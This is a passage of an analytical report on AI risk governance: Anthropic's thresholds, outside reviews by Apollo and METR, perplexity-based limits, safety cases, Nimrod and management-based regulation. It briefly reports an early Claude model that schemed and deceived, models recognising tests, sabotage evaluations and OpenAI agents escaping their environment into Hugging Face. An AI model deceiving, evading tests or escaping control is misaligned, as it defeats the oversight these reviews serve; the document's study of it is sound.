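Anthropic's earlier policy also had a threshold for AI that can do AI research, because such a model could bring every other danger sooner. A model reached this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. By early 2026, the automated tests had become too easy for the company to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, so it relied partly on a survey of 16 employees when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6.

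According to the system card, none of the 16 ultimately believed that the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. Five had initially given answers suggesting that it could. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or was more pessimistic on reflection. Asking again was reasonable because some of their original answers conflicted with one another, but Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers would have triggered stronger safeguards. A fairer check would have questioned all 16 again, in case some of the other 11 had been imagining a harder threshold. The respondents also worked for the company, and the sample was small. If no one in a random sample of 16 holds a view, up to about 17% of the workforce could still hold it, at the same 95% confidence level.

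Anthropic has since replaced this threshold. Under the current policy, a model reaches the new threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also does so if the rate of AI progress at least doubles and automation is a plausible cause. The first condition is a much higher bar than replacing one junior researcher.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The observed rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly. Suppose progress in some year is 100-fold. With a ninefold baseline, the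 model has reached the threshold. But if someone argues that the fastest earlier rate was 12-fold, the threshold rises to 144-fold and the model has not reached it. Although the definition looks purely numerical, applying it requires an estimate, because nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI.

Other judgements have no threshold test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that its models are "very unlikely" to have harmful goals that amount to severe and pervasive misalignment and that the company has not detected. Four claims support this conclusion, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training that these models received, and tests of their behaviour. Each claim alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent. If each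 independently halves the odds of hidden misalignment, the four together cut the odds to a sixteenth, but if all four share a blind spot, such as models that recognise when they are being tested, the real reduction could be close to a half. Anthropic lists more widespread awareness of testing among the limitations.

### Outside reviewers

Outsiders have examined some of these decisions. Before the release of Opus 4, Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, studied an early version and advised Anthropic not to deploy it because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic trained the model further and judged that the problem was largely gone from later versions. The review gave the company new information, though about deception rather than weapons.

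METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It estimated that the model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person roughly two hours and 17 minutes. It concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by automating AI research, sabotaging its developer or surviving on its own. METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers to questions about how it had trained the model. Later that year, METR reviewed a trial report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage. It agreed that the overall risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument.

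Such agreement has some value because METR had access to information that the public did not. Still, the developer chose the reviewer and the material, and could have released its model whatever the reviewer found. For its most capable models, Anthropic's policy now calls for at least one expert external reviewer with no stake in the result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. This would address the problem of developers choosing what reviewers see, but would not give the evaluators a veto.

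### Changing the rules and matching competitors

Developers' most consequential discretion may be their power to rewrite their own frameworks. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its framework separated what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to doing the latter on its own. It has also made commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

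Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem. It argues that catastrophic risk depends on every developer, so if a careful one stops while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research. The strength of this argument depends on how much risk shifts to the others. If three developers each create a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, the total is about 3%. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 2%. But if its customers and researchers move to the other two and raise their risks to 1.6% each, the total rises to about 3.2%. The pause therefore lowers the total only if the other two stay below 1.5% each. Anthropic does not estimate how much risk would shift, and it acknowledges that the situation it fears had not yet arisen when it made the change.

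Other developers have reserved similar discretion. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

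The second argument for flexibility is stronger. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. A test written into a policy in 2023 would measure very little now, and a company bound to it would have to either follow a useless rule or break its commitment. GovAI also thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice, though it adds that the effect depends on how Anthropic implements the change and how other companies react.

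In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic Zvi Mowshowitz objects that people made important decisions in reliance on the old promises, and describes flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle. A promise that binds only when it is convenient can't reassure anyone. The need for better tests doesn't explain why Anthropic also dropped the promise about the level of risk, because a company could keep the level fixed and leave the tests open. Anthropic concedes part of the point. It warns that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ultimately decide whose arguments are adequate.

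Developers sometimes hold back despite competition. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in late November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Both companies accepted some disadvantage by holding back, and each decided for itself when to do so.

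### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have to make this step more explicit. For each systemic risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers, normally in terms of a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then explains how the tiers determine whether the risk is acceptable. It may go ahead only if every systemic risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the risks again, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model, or not release it.

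The decision must also include a safety margin to allow for weak tests, changes in the model or its use, and safeguards that fail. In the trial with 40 novices, the best estimate is that the model multiplied their success by 1.8, but the plausible range extends up to 4.4. If a tier began where a model triples novices' success, a developer using the best estimate would conclude that the model hasn't reached the tier, while one using the upper end would conclude that it has, or run a larger trial. Under the Code, the margin should be "appropriate", and the developer chooses its size.

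Before release, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report with its reasons for finding the risks acceptable, the safety margins it used, and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The report also describes how the developer reached its decision and what part outside advice played. In most cases, the developer must also involve independent evaluators. Two developers may still choose different tiers, but an official can see from their reports whether each allowed for the uncertainty in a trial's results.

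### One number for every developer

Developers might have less discretion if they all calculated the same measure in the same way. In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested such a measure, called perplexity. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, took up his suggestion on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

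Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to guess the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To score it, the developer takes text that the model has not seen and notes the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

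where *n* = *N*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a better model scores lower. Researchers also call this quantity the pretraining loss. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7, but adds that he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers stop at an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone.

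The calculation would be objective if all developers used the same text and tokens, but they don't. Suppose two developers' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one developer's software splits the passage into 125 tokens, its model has a loss of 0.8 per token. If the other's splits it into 160, its model has a loss of 0.625 per token and appears to have crossed a limit of 0.7. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its scores in this way. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts.

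Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it seems to be far from the limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but a developer might also have honest reasons to change its training data or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and someone would then have to decide whether the change counts as cheating.

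Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures. He calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it can be manipulated and takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A cap on pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

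OpenAI's figures support the objection. Its models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the newer model was far more capable (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

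Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models anyone can download, capabilities at the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the leading edge of such models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If that held for the largest developers, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold for them, especially once a cap gave developers a reason to concentrate on whatever the cap didn't limit.

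Developers could also keep discovering better training methods during a pause without using them, and then advance very quickly when the limit rose. Larsen and colleagues take this seriously but would still welcome a limit, because even a temporary delay provides more time and developers could improve a flawed standard later. This is a good reason to try perplexity as one measure among several, but it also involves judging whether slower progress is worth its drawbacks, which people cannot settle with any score.

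Even an accurate and tamper-proof score would leave the main choices open. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. Developers would have to agree on whether a score of 0.70 or 0.68 is too dangerous without knowing what a model at either level can do. They would also have to judge when monitoring had improved enough to relax the limit, and perplexity provides no evidence about that.

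## Safety cases and the judgement they contain

A developer can write a safety case to show why its safeguards are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft for decades, and OpenAI recently began to require them for its models.

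### The parts of a safety case

The author starts with a top claim about the whole system and divides it into sub-claims that are easier to support. An argument explains why the top claim follows from the sub-claims, and evidence such as test results supports the sub-claims. A careful author also records and answers doubts, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), engineers often draw all this as a diagram, which they should begin when development starts and keep current until the system goes out of use.

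A small safety case for the ranking tool might look like this:

| Part | Content | Support | What a reviewer has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The tool is safe enough for employers who read every application | The argument below | What "safe enough" means |
| Argument | If sub-claims 1 to 4 are true, so is the top claim | The company's reasoning | Whether anything is missing |
| Sub-claim 1 | The company has found the important hazards | Combined lists from three teams | Whether the teams searched widely enough |
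| Sub-claim 2 | The tool wrongly ranks at most 3.5% of each group low | 30 errors among 1,000 random applications from each group | Whether the sample is large enough and resembles future applicants |
| Sub-claim 3 | Recruiters read low-ranked applications | Records from 10 of 50 employers | Whether the other 40 behave the same way, and whether opening a file means reading it |
| Sub-claim 4 | Yearly checks will reveal faults that nobody listed | A plan to read 150 random low-ranked applications | How much harm could happen between checks |
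| Doubt | The people who counted the errors may have underrated group B | A second panel reread 200 applications and mostly agreed | Whether the second panel shared the bias |

A reviewer could find at least two gaps here. The evidence for sub-claim 2 is too weak, because 30 errors in 1,000 applications are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.3%. The argument also omits privacy, so even if all four sub-claims were true, a data leak could still reveal which applicants have a disability. Both gaps would be much harder to notice in a folder of separate test reports.

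### Adding up confidence

Suppose a top claim depends on ten sub-claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the sub-claims are independent, the reviewer can be only about 60% sure that all ten are true (0.95 to the power of ten). To be 95% sure of all ten, the reviewer would have to be about 99.5% sure of each.

Independence is an assumption, and the same ten judgements can leave the reviewer anywhere from 50% to 95% sure that all ten sub-claims are true, depending on how the sub-claims are related. If the only possible error is a shared one, such as a bad sample that would make all ten false together, the figure is 95%. If at most one sub-claim can be false at a time, it is 50%, because the ten 5% chances add up. None of these figures is the probability that the tool is safe, since a tool can be safe even if one of the claims about it is false.

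In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such techniques and found examples where nine of them gave implausible results. One example covers 21 hazards, and the evidence that engineers have eliminated one of them is very poor. The score for how well the evidence supports the overall safety claim falls only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighs the poor evidence about this one. When Graydon and Holloway described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08. A company using this method could therefore make a failed test barely lower the score by dividing the hazards it has controlled into many separate entries.

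Unaided judgement isn't very stable. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly arguments supported their conclusions. When the students rated the same arguments again, their ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point. A reviewer would probably help a decision-maker more by naming the two or three weakest sub-claims than by giving one figure for the whole case.

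### From nuclear plants to oil platforms

According to *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, the use of safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in the 1950s, and Britain formally introduced it there in 1965. In the 1970s, a government committee on workplace safety criticised the usual approach of prescribing specific measures, because companies complied without thinking about their own risks and the rules were often out of date by the time they took effect. Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, adds that developers know more about their products than regulators do. It therefore makes sense for the developer to construct the argument and the regulator to examine it.

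The offshore industry adopted safety cases after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended them. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who worked for the British offshore regulator from 1991 to 2001, points out that Cullen wanted safety cases to supplement detailed rules.

It is hard to tell how much safer this has made the industry, because major accidents are rare and a company that writes a safety case usually changes other things at the same time. Habli and colleagues call the evidence poor, since it consists largely of interviews and accounts of individual projects. They think the useful question is whether companies would do more good by spending the same money on another safety activity.

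The best evidence that Wilkinson offers is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that the offshore regulations had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before, while others questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits, so it suggests that writing a safety case makes engineers think. It doesn't show that a finished case is a reliable sign that an installation is safe, and the Nimrod accident is the best-known reason to doubt this.

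### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017). An outside contractor had already prepared a safety case for the fleet, a large volume of paperwork which concluded that the aircraft was safe.

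*The Nimrod Review*, published in 2009, called this safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In passages that Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reprints, Haddon-Cave concluded that people working with proper skill and care would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He found that those who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the work as a paperwork exercise. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the review also identified earlier incidents that should have been a warning.

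The assumption behind "safe anyway" was weak even on statistical grounds. If a fleet flies for 30 years without a fatal fire, the true rate could still be as high as about one every ten years, at the usual 95% confidence level. A sceptical reader could have worked this out quickly, but the people involved had little wish to be sceptical.

Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", to remind authors that their task is to manage risk, not to assume safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. The new name would have changed little, because an author who believes an aircraft is safe can fill in a risk case just as carelessly.

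### Does the format invite bias?

The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks the Nimrod's problem is common to safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who set out to support a conclusion tend to look for evidence in its favour and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the problems Leveson identifies resemble those Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod case. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

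Leveson prefers that regulators require a specific process. In *NYTimes*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the company doesn't select which information to give the regulator. This is partly right. A company can leave an awkward test out of an argument more easily than it can skip a test that the regulator expects to see. But a required process still leaves many choices open. The two English hospital teams that applied the same method to the same treatment produced very different lists, so a team that wanted a short list could probably produce one without breaking any rule.

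Engineers who defend safety cases dispute how serious confirmation bias is. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to the same mailing list reports having seen no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases, and knowing companies that submit the same material for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation. Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias matters but says that the British and Australian offshore regulators guard against it by rigorously challenging each case. Wilkinson also objects that Leveson gives no source for the statement that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates. Both replies draw on professional experience, and Wilkinson helped to develop the offshore system. They show that experienced people have confidence in outside challenge, but not how many dangerous errors it catches.

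Authors can also look for evidence against their own case. Engineers call an argument that would undermine a claim a "defeater". For the ranking tool, a defeater might be that the test CVs had simpler layouts than real ones, and the company could answer it by testing 500 real CVs. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 12 of 19 practitioners said they had used defeaters. The study warns that an author can turn ordinary claims into defeaters and then refute them, which may raise confidence without adding any information. A long list of refuted defeaters is therefore weak evidence of quality unless someone other than the author proposed some of them.

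Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters central to their Assurance 2.0 approach, in which the author records each serious doubt and either resolves it or explains why the remaining doubt is acceptable. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) writes that assurance arguments should be "indefeasible", meaning that the authors have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change the assessment. This is a useful aim because it gives authors a reason to keep looking for objections after they have found enough support. It is much less useful as a test, since nobody can check that no possible new information would change the conclusion.

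### How far reviewers agree

Independent challenge is the most promising of these replies because it doesn't rely on authors to find their own mistakes. But its value depends on what reviewers notice. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers separately read three published safety cases and mark faulty reasoning. The table shows how many flaws each reviewer found, after the two agreed on which comments were valid.

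| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically | 15 | 18 | 4 |
| Storing radioactive waste in clay | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Managing air traffic across Europe | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The results for the first case exaggerate the difference between the reviewers. The case repeats one faulty inference many times, and reviewer A marked only the first few instances, while reviewer B marked them all. Even excluding flaws of that kind, though, reviewer A found ten and reviewer B found three, and none matched. Both reviewers complained about ambiguous language, for instance, but in different places.

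In the air traffic case, both reviewers noticed the same gap. The safety case included an argument that each area of airspace would be safe, but none that aircraft would be safe while passing from one area to the next. Agreement on a large flaw may matter more than disagreement on several small ones. However, the study involved only two reviewers, who had co-written the paper and who examined the form of the arguments, not whether the systems were safe. Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find more flaws, not to measure agreement, and their results are a good reason for a company to use two reviewers as well.

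Reviewers seem to agree more when the question is narrow. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used written definitions to rate the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score for 60% of the controls and were within one point of each other for 97%. They disagreed mainly where a document described a safeguard but nothing in the software showed that anyone enforced it. The evidence for the ranking tool has the same weakness if the company can show only an instruction telling recruiters to read every application. Records of which applications recruiters opened would reduce disagreement.

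### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier AI in earnest in 2024, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, made them part of its research programme. Its researchers have since published templates and sketches that developers can fill in. One template covers an "inability" argument, in which the developer claims that a model is not capable enough to cause a given harm, such as a serious cyberattack. A sketch covers a "control" argument, in which the developer claims that its safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it.

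Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, find that these documents are called safety cases but omit much of the method. One cyberattack template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of attack, but no argument linking the evidence to the claim. If the evidence were that a model failed 40 hacking tasks, the developer would still need to argue that real attacks are at least as hard as those tasks, and that a skilled attacker couldn't get better results from the model than the testers did. A reviewer would want to examine those two arguments first.

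The other main objection from Feakins and colleagues is that most of this work concerns the decision to release a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash during tests. They want a developer to explain, for example, how it chose training data to limit dangerous knowledge and how it will respond to problems after release. This would give reviewers more to examine. But engineers can predict how a new part will affect an engine much better than developers can predict how a change in training will affect a model, so a case for frontier AI will have to rely more heavily on tests.

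Setting the scope of an AI safety case also involves a value judgement. One influential framework covers only catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Under this definition, a developer could write an excellent safety case for a model without mentioning that companies use it to screen job applicants. Feakins and colleagues ask who decides where to draw such a line.

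Most safety cases that developers have published are still partial. In 2024, Anthropic released three sketches of components for a future safety case. Its *Risk Report* of August 2026, which makes a four-part argument about hidden harmful goals, comes closer to a full case.

OpenAI has gone further in making such documents part of its procedures. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which models misbehaved. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* announced that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and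 another before release.

This requirement partly answers the objection that AI safety cases begin too late. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI also set the requirement for itself, whereas the operator of an oil platform in British waters must satisfy an outside regulator. Without similar outside scrutiny, an AI safety case is less protected against the complacency that ruined the Nimrod safety case.

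Some AI safety researchers doubt that developers should write safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases distort how people reason about risk and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case requires developers to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That fairly describes the ideal, but Greenblatt is worried about what people will do in practice, and the Nimrod safety case supports his concern.

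### Unknown risks and exposed reasoning

A safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, for the same reasons that no list of AI harms can be complete. Other methods share this limit, but a safety case can conceal it because its top claim may cover far more than the hazards it examines. The top claim of the example safety case that Feakins and colleagues drew up for frontier AI is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, but the case examines only two dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction and models that hide their real goals. That is reasonable for an illustration, but in a real case the same argument would support only the narrower claim that the developer has those two dangers under control.

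An author can add a sub-claim that the list of hazards is complete enough, as in the case for the ranking tool, but a calculated total may then hide how much depends on that sub-claim. Graydon and Holloway tested one method by changing only the confidence that engineers had found all the hazards. When they lowered it from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%, though no sensible person who completely distrusted the list would still be that sure.

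The main argument in favour of safety cases is that they open a developer's reasoning to criticism. Anyone who reads the case for the ranking tool can object that it omits data leaks, and the company then has to add an argument or admit the gap. A reader might also know of a hazard that the company has never considered, so sharing the reasoning can reduce the number of unknown risks. Safety cases bring these benefits only if knowledgeable people outside the project can read them and the company has to answer their objections.

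The argument about exposure is therefore a good reason to write a safety case and have outsiders review it. But a successful review should not be treated as proof of safety, because some risks may still be unknown. For the ranking tool, the yearly check of 150 random applications should continue even if the case seems convincing.

### Checklists, risk registers and safety cases

Many companies rely on documents simpler than a safety case. A checklist is a fixed set of questions or tasks. A risk register, which safety engineers often call a hazard log, is a table listing each known hazard, the measures against it and the person responsible. The software company could record its concern about unfair rankings in any of the three.

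| Document | Possible entry | What it makes visible | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | "Bias test completed: yes" | Steps that someone forgot | Whether the test was any good, and hazards specific to this tool |
| Risk register | "Qualified people ranked too low. Measure: recruiter review. Owner: product manager. Status: closed" | Known hazards, unfinished work and who is responsible for it | Why the measure should work, and how hazards affect one another |
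| Safety case | "In a trial, recruiters found 6 of 20 wrongly ranked applicants, so review should cut errors in group B from 120 to 84 a year" | The steps from the evidence to the conclusion | Evidence that the author left out, and weak steps in a long document |

Only the safety case gives a reader enough information to object that a trial with 20 applicants is too small. It also takes the most work to write and review, and in a long one, readers can miss a poor argument because it is surrounded by good evidence about something else. A checklist is better for routine tasks, where the main danger is that a busy person forgets one. A register is better for following dozens of hazards from month to month, because readers can see which repairs are overdue without searching through an argument.

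The documents can support one another if people keep their purposes separate. The register can supply the hazards the safety case must address, and a checklist can help a reviewer notice a missing topic. Nine of the 19 practitioners in the 2024 study had used checklists to assess their confidence in a case, often just to confirm that it covered the required topics. A reviewer who did only that for the ranking tool would see that the company had tested the tool's error rate in both groups and mark the item complete, without noticing that the sample was too small.

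## What happens when regulators rely on firms' own risk assessments

A company may write a risk register or a safety case only because the law requires it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studies laws that require firms to analyse and plan for their own risks but largely let them choose the measures. Regulators used this approach for food, chemicals and pollution long before AI.

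Coglianese and Lazer compare management-based rules with two older kinds. A technology-based rule might require the company that sells the ranking tool to use a particular method of reducing bias. A performance-based rule might limit wrongly low rankings to 3.5% of each group. A management-based rule would require the company to look for causes of unfair ranking and plan how to deal with them.

A technology-based rule works best if firms resemble one another and their methods change slowly. A performance-based rule needs a result the regulator can measure at reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based regulation where neither condition holds. For decades, US meat inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Plants also differ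 too much for one detailed rulebook. Under rules issued in 1996, each plant therefore has to list the hazards at every stage of production, choose the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point and keep records.

Regulators hope to gain from what firms know about their own equipment and staff. A firm may find a cheaper or better measure than an official would, and its managers may follow rules more willingly if they wrote the rules themselves.

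Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply this reasoning to AI, which they consider too varied and fast-changing for fixed rules. For example, a ban on using race as an input wouldn't stop a model from discriminating by postcode, and it could keep the developer from discovering that the model does so. They accept ordinary performance tests for narrow products such as AI-assisted brakes. The ranking tool also has a single task, and a regulator could measure its errors, so their argument is weaker for it than for general-purpose models. Even if fixed rules suit general-purpose models poorly, that doesn't show that firms' own plans will reduce the risk.

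### When planning doesn't pay

Coglianese and Lazer analyse the firm's choice in two stages, planning and then carrying out the plan. Suppose the software company suspects that its tool treats career breaks unfairly. Investigating would cost it €50,000. Fixing the fault would cost €200,000 more than the company would gain from a better product. Without a penalty, the company would neither investigate nor fix the fault.

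Now suppose the regulator sets an expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) of €60,000 for failing to investigate. The company investigates, because that costs only €50,000, but it doesn't fix the fault. The regulator then adds an expected penalty of €250,000 for leaving a known fault in place. If the company investigated, it would now pay €200,000 for the repair to avoid that penalty. But it can foresee that investigating would cost €250,000 in total, while refusing to investigate still costs only €60,000, so it no longer investigates.

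To get both the investigation and the repair, the regulator has to raise the first penalty above €250,000 as well. If it catches only one offender in 20, the fine has to be more than €5 million.

The company could also take the easier option of writing a respectable plan that leaves out career breaks. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may treat planning as a paper exercise. They also point out that firms can most easily hide the hazards that only an insider would notice, which are the reason regulators rely on firms at all.

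Early experience with the food rules shows how much this approach depends on inspectors. The US Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors about once a year and usually examined one product line. In about half of these inspections, that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors still had plans that broke them. Meat plants had government inspectors on site all the time, but those inspectors could check only whether a plant followed its plan, and they lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans.

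These figures describe compliance and inspection. They don't reveal whether food became safer, which would require a comparison with similar plants outside the rules.

### Pollution planning in 14 US states

In the early 1990s, 14 US states began to require factories to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those in these states with those in other states over time. Toxic releases fell further at the plants that had to plan, and these plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the difference in releases that Bennear found at nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) per plant.

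Requiring firms to plan may lead them to make changes even if they have no duty to act on the plan. Massachusetts required factories to make plans but not to carry them out, in the hope that they would find savings. In one survey, about 80% of factories said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. A factory that wastes less solvent saves money because it buys less of it. By contrast, a company that makes its hiring tool fairer to people with career breaks may spend money on the change without any financial return.

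The main weakness of the pollution evidence is that plants reported their own releases, and only above certain thresholds, so reported releases can change without a matching change in pollution. For example, if a plant must report a chemical only when it uses at least 10,000 pounds a year, cutting its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 reduces its reported releases to zero. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, report that this effect may explain up to 40% of the total apparent decline in Massachusetts. Bennear measured the difference between states, so the effect would undermine that comparison only if plants that had to plan dropped below the thresholds more often than the others did. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, regulators' ability to monitor plants could also raise or lower reported releases, depending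 on how well the regulators can verify the figures.

Other evidence on environmental management is mixed. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 factories. Those whose customers had required them to adopt a management system reported better energy use, more recycling and fewer spills, but no significant advantage on other measures. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme and reported large improvements, but they had made many of these before the programme began. Water quality in Boston's Charles River improved under a management-based initiative, but the researchers who studied it gave much of the credit to inspections and enforcement.

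The comparison between states is the best evidence here that requiring firms to plan can reduce harm, at least where they can save money by acting on what they find.

### How German banks estimated their own risks

Banks have a much stronger reason to understate their risks. They have to finance part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that they can absorb losses. Capital is expensive, and regulators require more of it for riskier loans.

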